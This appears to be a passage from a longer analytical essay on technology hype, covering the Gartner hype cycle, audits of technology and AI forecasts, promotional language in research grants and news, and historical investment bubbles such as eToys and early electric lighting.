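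*The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's data and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. But it used the same 46 technologies and three cases as the other paper, so the two papers amount to one test. Seven years of charts also can't show a whole cycle for a technology that takes decades.

The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's main charts for emerging technologies in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts, over fifty of them for only one year. Mullany found just a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved through the phases roughly as expected, such as cloud computing, 3D printing, natural-language search and electronic ink. The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which became ordinary, and "emergent computing", which people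 forgot. It also showed speech recognition as nearly mature, although it needed decades more work.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with more Gartner data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover.

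These two figures imply that about half of all technologies enter the trough, if rising again means reaching widespread use. Out of 100 technologies, 50 would enter it, 20 would recover and 30 would not. The other 50 would never go through the boom and bust, because people adopted them steadily or they faded before reaching the trough.

The estimate that six in ten never recover may be too high. A technology that entered the trough in 2020 had only four years to recover before The Economist counted it, and some technologies leave the charts because they have become parts of other products. If 10 of the 30 apparent failures were slow or hidden successes, the recovery rate would rise from 40% to 60%, though still only 30 of the 100 technologies would complete the cycle.

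A larger problem is that the judges disagree about which technologies followed the curve. The Economist treats two of Mullany's four examples as counterexamples. It says cloud computing rose in a nearly straight line, and 3D printing at home went from euphoria to panic without recovering. They may disagree about 3D printing because they have different uses in mind, since factories adopted it and households mostly didn't. Still, if two careful readers can classify the same technology in opposite ways, a figure such as "a fifth" depends heavily on who classifies the technologies.

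The evidence is better for the first half of the curve, in which attention surges and then slumps. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, describe research that analysed several thousand public statements of expectation about Dutch biofuels from 2000 to 2008 and found signs of hype cycles in all three fuels studied. They observe that most academic work on the subject uses news, patents or web searches to confirm that such patterns exist, but does not explain how they lead to adoption. A surge and slump in attention is not evidence that widespread use will follow.

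### One line for two things

The recovery on Gartner's chart comes partly from measuring different things at different times. Linden and Fenn write that publicity largely determines a technology's position in the early phases, while performance and adoption matter more later. The line therefore starts close to Fosdick's publicity curve and ends close to his usefulness curve. In 1990, DB2 would have been in the trough if judged by the number of articles about it, but on the plateau if judged by its number of customers.

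This also limits what Steinert and Leifer could show with articles and searches. Press coverage falls both when a technology fails and when it becomes too ordinary to write about. Telling these cases apart requires a separate measure of use, which Fosdick's second curve was meant to provide.

Another fault is that technologies appear late on the charts and then vanish. The cryptocurrency critic David Gerard points out that the smartphone first appeared in 2006 on the slope of enlightenment, without having passed through a peak. Gartner has also limited how long technologies can stay on some charts, to make room for newer ones. This is sensible for customers who want to hear about new things, but anyone who looks only at the latest chart sees few of the technologies that failed.

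Even a technology's label can change meaning from one chart to the next. Gartner put cloud AI services on the slope of enlightenment in 2023 and back in the trough in 2024, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). Gartner explained that many services based on generative AI had come to market, and that customers had trouble with their capacity, reliability and cost. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the two charts used the same name for different sets of products.

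The curve's most misleading feature is that every technology on it eventually recovers. Fosdick drew his usefulness curve for technologies that succeed, and he told managers that before buying a product they should ask which companies had actually used it. Gartner applied a similar curve to technologies whose success was still in doubt. According to Gerard, promoters of Bitcoin and blockchain often cite the hype cycle as evidence that a slump is temporary.

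Linden and Fenn described extinct technologies in 2003, 15 years before the Gartner report whose category "obsolete before plateau" Gerard treats as a late admission that technologies can fail. But the curve has no branch leading down from the trough, so someone who sees only the picture won't learn that some technologies go extinct.

The exceptions can mislead too. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed video on demand as a "ghost", a technology that worked but lacked enough users or a business case. Netflix began streaming films four years later. Linden and Fenn had said that ghosts might return, so their account is hard to prove wrong, but it offers little help in deciding whether to start a streaming company.

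### Advice about when to buy

Gartner defends the curve as a way to help companies decide when to adopt a technology. Linden and Fenn say that a company should not buy something just because everyone is excited about it, or dismiss it just because it has disappointed people. Companies that like risk can move early if the technology matters to their strategy, while cautious ones should usually wait. Gartner still tells its customers to match their timing to their appetite for risk. Linden and Fenn recommend other tools for choosing between technologies.

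The hype cycle's warning about the peak is sound even if most technologies never recover, but its advice about the trough depends much more on how many do. For example, a company could spend 100 now on a technology in the trough and get back 200 if the technology recovers. It could instead wait until the recovery is visible, but by then competition will have reduced the return to 150.

If recovery were certain, buying now would gain 100 and waiting would gain only 50. At The Economist's recovery rate of 40%, buying now loses 20 on average (0.4 × 200 − 100), while waiting gains 20 (0.4 × 50) because the company spends nothing on the technologies that fail. Buying now is better only if the chance of recovery is above two-thirds, so a manager who takes the hype cycle to mean that every technology recovers will buy too early.

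Linden and Fenn's advice is more careful than this. They suggest that a company "start looking" at the technology in the trough, which costs much less than buying it. Their defence would be much stronger if companies that followed the chart's timing did better than similar companies that ignored it, which could be true even if few technologies complete the cycle.

### A hundred innovations by 2000

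Dated forecasts are easier to score than positions on a curve. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel considered about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields.

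Kahn and Wiener correctly expected home computers, automated banking and perhaps two-way pocket phones. They also expected people to hibernate for months or years, artificial moons to light large areas at night, and engineers to use nuclear explosives for mining. If their "very likely" means a chance of at least 80%, they were well calibrated about computing and far too confident about most other things.

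Albright's explanation is that computing had a long, steady trend that forecasters could extend. Each generation of chips was cheaper and more powerful, and many applications became practical once the price fell far enough. Forecasters of human hibernation had no comparable trend to extend.

An audit of this kind can detect forecast dates that were too early but not those that were too late. Kahn and Wiener's forecast that an innovation would arrive by 2000 counts as correct whether it arrived in 1970 or in 1999. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues looked at errors in both directions in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) and found that forecasters overestimated the time an event would take about as often as they underestimated it. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts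 about computers and robots again did better than the rest.

The cost of solar power fell much faster than forecasters projected. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but the cost fell by about 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 cost about $20 in 2020, rather than the $77 implied by the average projection.

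Mass-produced technologies that improve in small steps, such as chips and solar panels, seem easy to underestimate because yearly gains compound. Kahn and Wiener's worst forecasts mostly required a new scientific discovery, an enormous single project or a market that nobody had shown to exist. This pattern is plausible, but someone who already knows the results can too easily fit technologies into it.

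### AI forecasts that have come due

Companies mostly predicted self-driving cars too early. In 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals by 2021. It missed that date, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving company, Argo AI. General Motors said in 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in several cities by 2019, but it did not begin charging passengers until June 2022, and then only in San Francisco.

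Both examples come from Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese analysis of AI companies and bubbles. It includes 239 public predictions and promises about AI with a target year, the earliest from 1958. It reports that 13 were kept on time, 5 were kept late, 17 were partly kept and 89 remain unkept, and it puts the share kept on time at about 10%.

Those figures add up to only 124, so the 10% is 13 out of 124. Huxiu gives no outcome for the other 115. Many of these may not have come due yet, in which case leaving them out is correct, but a reader could easily take the 10% to mean a tenth of all 239.

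How Huxiu selected the promises matters more. It lists the kinds of people who made them, including researchers, entrepreneurs and governments, but gives no rule for which promises it included. A famous person's broken promise is much easier to find than a dull one that an engineer kept. Elon Musk alone made 78 of the 239 promises. Of all 239, 95 concern self-driving, and 6 of those came true.

Excluding Musk's promises leaves 8 on-time successes and an on-time rate between 7% and 17%, depending on how many of his promises have come due. That is still low, so his promises alone don't explain the low overall rate. But a single rate for all AI promises leaves out a lot if two-fifths of them are about cars.

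An audit can also count one late product several times. If an executive says every January that a product will arrive that year, and it arrives in the ninth year, the audit will record eight failures and one success. Those results fairly measure the executive's reliability, but they all come from one product. Huxiu counts such promises as separate evidence for its rule of thumb that something promised in three years will probably take ten or more. For all these reasons, Huxiu's audit is weaker evidence than Albright's, which began with a complete list that somebody else had published 35 years earlier.

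Huxiu's funding data are more useful for checking a forecast by Gartner. In August 2024, Gartner (2024) placed generative AI past the peak of inflated expectations, with the trough next on its curve. By Huxiu's count, investment in companies building the most advanced models then roughly tripled in 2025 and tripled again in the first eleven months of 2026. Business customers may well have become disillusioned in that time, as Gartner's analysts expected, while investors grew more excited, but Gartner's single curve cannot show both changes.

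Forecasts of how well AI would do on tests have often been too cautious. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest with prizes for predicting AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). At the start, the best system solved about 7% of MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best system reached 50.3%. They also expected 57.1% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and the best system scored 67.5%.

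Although the forecasters were too cautious about other results, they overestimated progress on a benchmark that measured whether programs could still recognise pictures altered to fool them. They expected a score of 70.4%, but the best program reached 66.6%.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists in AI gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result alone would not discredit anyone, since events with a 2.3% chance do happen, but it was the same kind of error as the one about MATH. The specialists, who knew more about the technology, were less wrong than the forecasters.

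In May 2024 people were both overestimating and underestimating AI progress. In *The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam*, Mims (2024) mentioned that Musk had just predicted human-level AI for the following year, but argued that AI's improvement was slowing. By the end of 2025 no system could do everything a person can, but a slowdown is hard to reconcile with that summer's Olympiad results.

One reason for the contrast between cars and mathematics is that driving has to be reliable in ordinary use. A car that can handle only half of all junctions is useless, even though solving half of a set of mathematics problems is impressive progress for a system. Proving that a car is safe also takes a long time. In 2013, American roads had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. If driverless cars were equally dangerous, and each death came from a separate accident, their chance of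 covering *n* miles without a death would be about *e* to the power of −1.09*n*/100,000,000. That chance falls to 5% at 275 million miles.

A company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its self-driving cars were no more dangerous than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing whether a program can solve a mathematics problem takes far less time.

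Incentives could also explain the contrast. An early launch date could help a company attract investors and engineers, while Steinhardt's forecasters won money only for being accurate. Comparing companies' dates for driverless taxis with the dates that paid forecasters gave in the same years could separate the two explanations. If the paid forecasters were just as far off, incentives could not be the main reason.

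## Promotional language in grants, papers and news

A claim about a new treatment or machine usually passes through several texts before the public hears of it. Scientists make the claim in a grant application and then in a paper. Their university may repeat it in a press release, which journalists turn into a story. Researchers have studied the wording at each step by counting promotional words such as "novel" or by checking whether one text claims more than the one before it. Most of the large studies concern medical research.

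### Grant applications

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, analysed all 901,717 abstracts in the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) archive of funded medical research projects from 1985 to 2020. They began with the 1,888 adjectives that had become significantly more or less common between those two years. After removing technical terms, a linguist and a biomedical researcher read examples of how the remaining adjectives were used. They asked whether each adjective could be deleted or replaced with a neutral one without changing the information in the sentence. They counted an adjective as hype if more than 30% of its uses were promotional.

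This left 139 adjectives, of which 130 had become more common. The share of abstracts containing at least one of them rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. "Novel", "critical" and "key" increased the most. "Important" and "major" declined, perhaps because applicants had switched to stronger words.

This increase is easy to exaggerate. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the frequency of the 139 adjectives rose from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words. In an abstract of average length, that is a rise from two or three hype adjectives to about five. But *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the same increase as more than 1,300%.

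The larger figure is the average of the percentage rises for each of the 130 adjectives, and rare words dominate it. "Sustainable", for example, appeared once in 1985, and its use rose by 25,157%. If one word goes from 1 use to 100 and another from 1,000 to 1,100, the average rise is 4,955%, even though total use rises by only about 20%.

Millar and colleagues' list of 139 adjectives also favours change, because it leaves out any promotional adjective that stayed equally popular throughout. "Excellent" is not on the list, although they use it as an example of hype.

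Some words on the list often carry information. "There is an unmet need for a safer and more effective treatment" contains three of them but may describe a disease accurately. False claims can also avoid these words. Theranos could have claimed to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood without using a single word on the list. *Hype or not?* (2025) addresses part of this problem by working out how software could detect promotional language in medical research, but warns that people could also use its findings to add hype.

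Funders may also encourage promotional language. The NIH tells its reviewers to score proposals for significance and innovation, among other things, so an applicant who writes "innovative" is partly responding to the review criteria.

### Whether the words win money

The NIH archive contains only successful applications, so it can't show whether hype helps applicants win funding. Peng and colleagues obtained both successful and rejected applications. Of these, 13,520 went to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and 3,210 went from scientists at one American university to the NIH or the National Science Foundation. They counted the same 139 words and estimated how the chance of funding varied with how often the words appeared, allowing for the applicant's publications, citations and earlier grants, and for the proposal's length and readability.

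At the Danish foundation, each additional promotional word per hundred was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding. A typical proposal has about one such word per hundred, so adding another would roughly double its promotional language. The standard deviation between proposals is about 0.4 words per hundred, or eleven words in a proposal of average length. An increase of one standard deviation would be associated with a rise in the chance of funding from 16.8%, the foundation's average, to about 19%.

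The raw difference is smaller still. Among the medical applications that Qiu and colleagues studied, promotional words made up 1.02% of the text in proposals the Danish foundation funded and 0.98% in those it rejected, a difference of about one word in a 2,800-word proposal. The figures for the NIH were 0.93% and 0.89%. The two studies share most of their authors and use the foundation's applications from the same years, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

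Promotional words may persuade reviewers, or they may be more common in better proposals. Peng and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. They rated a proposal as more original if its bibliography cited journals that scientists seldom cite together, and proposals with more promotional words scored higher. If the foundation funded them, these proposals also tended to produce papers in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent articles are cited.

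But originality, measured this way, did not predict funding. This suggests that promotional words were not linked to funding only because they marked original work. The measure is crude, though, and reviewers may reward kinds of originality that a bibliography does not reveal. They may also reward the polish a draft gains when experienced colleagues read it, and those colleagues may add promotional words.

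Peng and colleagues also replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms, such as "different" for "revolutionary". When they replaced all of them, software trained to recognise positive sentences gave lower scores to about 92% of the NIH proposals. Human reviewers might react the same way, but none took part in the test.

Another of their results makes it less likely that a positive tone wins reviewers over. When they used both the software's tone score and the share of promotional words to predict the Danish foundation's decisions, only the share of promotional words helped. If tone did win them over, the score should have kept some predictive power, unless the software measures tone badly.

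A direct test would be to give reviewers a promotional and a neutral version of the same proposal. The neutral version would have to read equally well, which is hard to achieve by swapping words. For example, one replacement turned "an imperative need" into the redundant "a necessary need".

Qiu and colleagues found that the youngest applicants used nearly 50% more promotional words than the oldest, and that applicants asking for the most money used more than those asking for the least. This fits the idea that people with a short record have to rely on promises, although younger scientists may instead have learned to write when the style was already common.

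Even if promotional language does win grants, it mostly moves money from one applicant to another. A foundation that can afford to fund 17% of proposals will still fund 17% if every applicant praises their own work twice as much. This could explain why the language keeps escalating, since applicants who stay modest would lose grants to those who don't. For a whole field to get more money, its supporters have to persuade the people who set the budget, as the advocates of nanotechnology did in Congress.

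### From grant to paper

Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), in *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, searched PubMed, a large database of medical research, for 25 positive words chosen in advance, such as "promising" and "groundbreaking". The share of papers with at least one of these words in the title or abstract rose nearly ninefold, from 2.0% in 1974–80 to 17.5% in 2014. They report an increase of 880%, which would be nearly tenfold.

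A general change in English explains little of this increase, because the same positive words became only 46% more common in books between 1975 and 2009. Neutral words such as "blood" and "patient" did not become more common in abstracts, while the share of abstracts with negative words rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. The increase in positive words was smaller in a group of leading journals, where the share of abstracts containing them rose from 1.1% to 8.9%. Vinkers and colleagues suggest that stricter editing and peer review may be the reason.

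Longer abstracts can't fully account for the rise from 2% to 17.5% in the share with a listed word. They would have more chances to include one, and Vinkers and colleagues did not adjust for length. But if the words had stayed equally common, abstracts would have had to become about 9.5 times as long to produce that rise.

It is harder to tell how much of the enthusiasm was justified. Words like "novel" and "robust" can be accurate, as when a gene has not been described before or a result holds under a different method. Vinkers and colleagues accept that science may have improved enough to deserve some of the praise. But all 25 words became more common, including "amazing" and "spectacular", which are hard to justify as technical terms.

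Authors may benefit from promotional language. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reports that papers with promotional abstracts also get more public attention. As with grants, the language may not be the cause, because authors may save their strongest words for their best results. The same paper cites earlier research that found cautious wording became less common in the journal *Science* over 25 years. Writers can strengthen a claim by deleting "may", a change that a list of positive words would not detect.

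Some of the promotional language in papers could come from the grant applications for the research. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, examined 2.39 million abstracts of papers from NIH-funded research. They found that 133 of the 139 promotional adjectives they studied had become more common, and that the trends resembled those in applications. They conclude that salesmanship in papers is partly a "downstream effect" of the language scientists use to win funding. However, both trends rose for 35 years, so they would look related even if the language in applications had not influenced the papers.

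*Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research* compares individual grants with the papers that followed. In the papers, more technical language largely replaced the grants' inflated wording. This is compatible with the long-term rise in promotional language in papers, because a paper today may contain more of it than one from 1985 but less than its own grant application. If so, some of the hype in grant applications reaches only the people who decide on funding.

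### From paper to press release and news

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues at Cardiff University compared 462 press releases about health research with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. Twenty leading British universities had issued the releases in 2011. The researchers counted a release or story as exaggerated if it gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, made a stronger claim about cause from a correlation, or went further in applying results from animals, cells or computer simulations to people.

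They rated claims about cause on a scale of strength. In their example, the weakest wording is that drinking wine "is associated with" increased cancer rates, and stronger wordings are that it "might increase", "can increase" or "increases" cancer risk. They compared the paper's abstract and discussion with the title and first two sentences of the release or story. A second person coded about a quarter of the material, and the two coders agreed 91% of the time.

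| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated after such a release | Stories that exaggerated after other releases | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Non-human results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratios make the differences look larger than the percentages do. For non-human research, stories were about nine times as likely to exaggerate if the press release did, but the odds ratio was 56. That ratio is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 211, because it comes from only 115 stories.

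Going by these figures, about three-quarters of the stories with exaggerated advice followed a release that already contained some. In the rest, the exaggeration entered after the release. Sumner and colleagues don't mainly blame press officers, because scientists usually help draft the releases and approve them.

The comparison does not prove that the releases caused the errors in the news. A press officer and a journalist who read a paper reporting a link between wine and cancer may make the same mistake independently. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since journalists often take quotations and facts from press releases, but settling the matter requires a randomised trial of press releases.

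Using the paper as a baseline also misclassifies some stories. A story that repeats a claim the paper's data don't support will count as accurate, and one that corrects an overly cautious paper will count as exaggerated. Sumner and colleagues think the first error is more common, because scientists are under pressure to publish, and that their figures are therefore probably too low.

Getting into the news is an obvious reason to exaggerate in a press release, but Sumner and colleagues found no clear evidence that exaggeration helps. At least one news story followed 59% of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of those without it. The shares were 57% and 50% for exaggerated claims about cause, and 50% and 43% for exaggerated claims from non-human research.

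None of these differences is statistically significant, but exaggerated releases did about seven percentage points better in each case, and the confidence intervals allow for an advantage of more than 20 points. The data are therefore too weak to show that exaggeration doesn't help a release get coverage. There was also no sign that caution put journalists off. Releases with a caveat about cause got coverage 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those without one, although few releases had caveats.

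In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report that exaggerated claims about cause became less common in press releases after the Cardiff study. Press officers may have responded to the criticism, but the fall could also have other causes.

An earlier study had more favorable findings about newspapers. In 2004 Tania Bubela and Timothy Caulfield compared more than 600 newspaper articles about genetics with the scientific papers they reported on. The articles came from 26 newspapers in four countries between 1995 and 2001, according to *Pharmacogenetics and the print media*. Bubela and Caulfield found that most articles stayed close to their source, and judged that only 11% made moderately or highly exaggerated claims.

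The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Sumner and colleagues counted any step up their scale, even from "might" to "can", a change that Bubela and Caulfield could have treated as slight exaggeration or none. Sumner's rates also come only from research where a particular kind of exaggeration was possible, such as studies of animals. Neither study shows that the original papers were free of hype. Caulfield (2004), in *The Commercialisation of Medical and Scientific Reporting*, questioned whether it was fair to blame only the press, because commercial influences on research can lead to hype in the news.

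### The tone and sources of AI news

Recent studies of AI coverage differ on whether it is enthusiastic or wary, partly because they cover different countries. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) examined 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. It used two language models to state the moral of each story in a sentence and a few keywords. The morals more often concerned risk, scepticism and greed in North America, and progress and cooperation elsewhere.

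This caution may have little to do with AI. About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with between 13% and 15% in the other regions. But about 41% of a comparison group of North American articles that were not mainly about AI were also negative.

Piper and Pearman also report that North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15 percentage points to 5 once they adjusted for the tone of each article. This is weaker evidence, because a warning about AI itself makes an article more negative, so adjusting for tone removes some of the concern they were trying to measure.

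*Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading US daily newspapers, also found that coverage was cautious and focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculation. Coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors.

Coverage was more positive in a broader sample. The media-monitoring company Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 500 outlets around the world in 2025 and classed 57% of the AI coverage as positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. Carma also surveyed 6,300 people and found that the media overstated the public's excitement in most of the countries covered.

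Even newspaper articles with a cautious tone can quote many company employees. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. A reader who wants to know what an AI system can do will mostly hear from people in the industry that sells it. Quoting them doesn't imply that the newspaper believes them, and a story about a lawsuit against an AI company ought to quote the company.

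Industry was already prominent in AI news before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements or initiatives. About 33% of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia, as Nielsen recounts in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He also cites a review of 30 studies of AI coverage, which found that most reported "largely positive evaluations".

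The Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, changed the finding that a third of the *sources* came from industry into a claim that a third of the *articles* were based on industry sources. Journalism.co.uk's *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry* repeated this claim. If every article quoted one executive and two academics, a third of the sources would come from industry, but every article would have an industry source.

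Readers can't tell from an article's tone or choice of sources whether it exaggerates. An enthusiastic article can be accurate, and a pessimistic one can exaggerate by accepting a company's boldest claims, which is known as criti-hype.

Finding exaggeration would require checking each claim against the evidence, as the Cardiff team did. This is harder for AI because many company announcements have no peer-reviewed paper behind them. Researchers could instead compare claims about what a system can do with its test results. They would have to use the results available when the story appeared, since a false claim may become true within months.

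### How newsrooms choose technology stories

Newspapers can also mislead by their choice of subjects, even if every story is accurate. Editors favour events that are new or surprising, affect their readers or involve famous people. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles in the British study. A product launch suits these preferences because it happens on a particular day and comes with pictures and an executive to quote. A small improvement in a component that only factories buy has none of these advantages. This may be one reason programmable controllers got so much less attention than robots in the 1980s.

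Few newsrooms have reporters who can investigate much beyond the claims in an announcement. Brennen says in the institute's press release that AI coverage developed while news organisations were cutting specialist reporting, including science and technology journalism. Sumner and colleagues say that journalists have to produce more copy in less time. A general reporter can turn a press release into a story in an afternoon, but testing whether a new battery lasts as long as its maker claims would take a laboratory and several months.

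The news desk that covers a technology may also matter. Nielsen cites research showing that Canadian media treat AI more as business news than as science and technology news. A business reporter has good reason to ask which company will win the market, and may assume that the product works.

The wording of a press release may affect news coverage less than who sends it and what it is about. In the Cardiff study, the share of a university's press releases that led to at least one news story ranged from 8% to 87%, and was almost unrelated to how often the university exaggerated.

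Much research gets little or no coverage. *Pharmacogenetics and the print media* counted only 230 articles mentioning pharmacogenetics, the study of how genes affect people's responses to drugs, in widely read British newspapers over eleven years. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung alone published more than half that many articles about fuel cells in 2001. *Scientific clickbait* (Morosoli, Colodro-Conde and colleagues, 2024) looked for online coverage of 3,555 papers that searched the human genome for variants linked to particular traits, and found it for only 22.9%.

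Newspapers are also much more likely to report the first study of a question than the later studies that check it. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* covers 4,723 papers on links between diseases and possible risk factors. Newspapers reported 13.1% of the initial studies and 2.4% of the later ones. Outside lifestyle research, initial studies made up 9% of the papers but 52% of those that newspapers covered.

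This strengthens the selection effect, because later studies tend to find weaker results and reach fewer readers. In *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False*, Gonon, Konsman and colleagues (2012) took the ten papers from the 1990s on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that newspapers had reported most. They compared these papers with the relevant research up to 2011 and concluded that most such findings turn out to be false.

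Lifestyle research is an exception. Newspapers covered 9.7% of later lifestyle studies, not much less than the 12.8% of initial ones. Editors may return to diet and exercise because readers can act on the news. Few readers can act on news about a technology that isn't on sale yet, so newspapers will probably cover it mostly when it is announced and much less when others test whether it works.

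## What investors paid for

Share prices show what investors thought a new technology was worth before anyone knew how it would turn out. A price that soars and then collapses isn't enough to prove there was a bubble, so researchers also need evidence about who was buying and why.

### Innovations that never had a bubble

Unlike most studies of bubbles, *Bubbles and Crashes* (Goldfarb and Kirsch, 2019) also covers innovations that could have had a bubble but didn't. Goldfarb and Kirsch took 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 from research on long waves in the economy, which had picked them for their economic importance. They then tested their conclusions on 30 later technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery.

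An exciting story accompanied the dot-com bubble, but it can help explain the bubble only if innovations without bubbles tended to lack such a story. Testing this explanation required comparing innovations that had bubbles with ones that didn't.

Insulin is one of the technologies around which Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation, even though from 1922 it kept alive children with diabetes who would otherwise have died. Investors in the United States had few ways to bet on it, because its maker, Eli Lilly, was family-owned and already sold many other drugs.

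### Four conditions

The comparison led Goldfarb and Kirsch to four conditions that make a bubble more likely.

| Condition | Where it was strong | Where it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about how the technology will make money, and for whom | Early radio, when the profits might have come from stations, receivers or broadcasting equipment | The telephone, once the courts had upheld Bell's patents |
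| Pure plays, companies whose fortunes depend almost wholly on the technology | Electric cars, through Tesla | Electric cars, through General Motors |
| A story that aligns investors' beliefs | Aviation after Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic in 1927 | Polyester |
| Novice investors | Electric lighting in London | Electric lighting in Cleveland |

Uncertainty about who will profit can push up the price of a whole industry. Suppose ten companies compete for a market that will be worth 1,000 to whichever one wins. Together they should be worth 1,000. But if each company has backers who put its chance at 30%, and people who disagree don't trade its shares, the ten will sell for 3,000 in total. If a patent gives the whole market to one company, even its most optimistic backer has no reason to pay more than 1,000 for it.

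A story leads investors to buy in at the same time. After Lindbergh's flight, 127 companies connected with airlines and aircraft sold shares to the public. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no event comparable to the flight for polyester or the laser, neither of which had a boom and bust. They also think it was easier to tell a story about human flight than about Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic.

Novices are more likely to buy when they think they understand a technology, and anybody in the late 1990s could see that the internet was useful. Customers of the online broker E\*Trade were over seven times as likely to buy shares with borrowed money as customers of Merrill Lynch, which offered a full advisory service. Many professionals were new too. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000.

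Electric lighting shows how much access to a stock market can matter. In 1879 Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with twelve arc lamps. The city's business elite financed his company, mostly through personal connections, and seldom traded the shares. A London company set up to sell the same system created several smaller companies, called "little Brushes", each with its own territory. London's stock exchange listed small companies and settled trades every two weeks, so people could buy shares they couldn't yet pay for. British investors put £7 million into electrical companies in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May, the value of the main Brush company fell by £600,000 in three days.

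London and Cleveland had the same lamps, so the lamps cannot explain why only London had a bubble. But the cities differed in other ways. For example, British lighting companies received local monopolies, which may have attracted investors of every kind. Few Cleveland shares had a published price, so a boom there would have left much less evidence.

### A toy shop and a telephone company

In February 2000 investors valued the online toy shop eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us. eToys had sales of $30 million in 1999, which Toys "R" Us matched in a single day. Toys "R" Us also made a profit of $376 million that year. eToys lost money, and its chief executive boasted of doing so on purpose to build the brand.

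To justify its price with a return of 10% a year, eToys would have had to be worth about $20 billion after ten years. Toys "R" Us, its larger rival, was worth about 15 times its yearly profit. At the same ratio, eToys would have needed a profit of $1.3 billion in 2010, about three and a half times what Toys "R" Us was earning. Investors could reasonably have paid something for the chance of this, but they paid as if it would happen. The shares fell from $86 to $6.25 by November 2000 and then to 9 cents, and the company closed in March 2001.

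Telephone shares also changed sharply in price. In 1879, National Bell could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100. Western Union, the telegraph giant, then settled its legal dispute with Bell and agreed to stay out of telephones. A few months after the $50 sale, the last batch sold for $600 each. Investors had learned something important about Bell's future, whereas eToys had mainly shown that it could attract visitors while losing money.

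The buyers were different too. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that twelve people owned 56% of National Bell's shares, and the other 326 shareholders owned an average of more than eleven each. At face value, a holding that size cost three times what an average worker earned in a year. Later, when the public could buy telephone shares more easily, the price rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, halved by the summer of 1884, and recovered to between $200 and $230 by 1889. Goldfarb and Kirsch can't say for certain whether any of this was a bubble.

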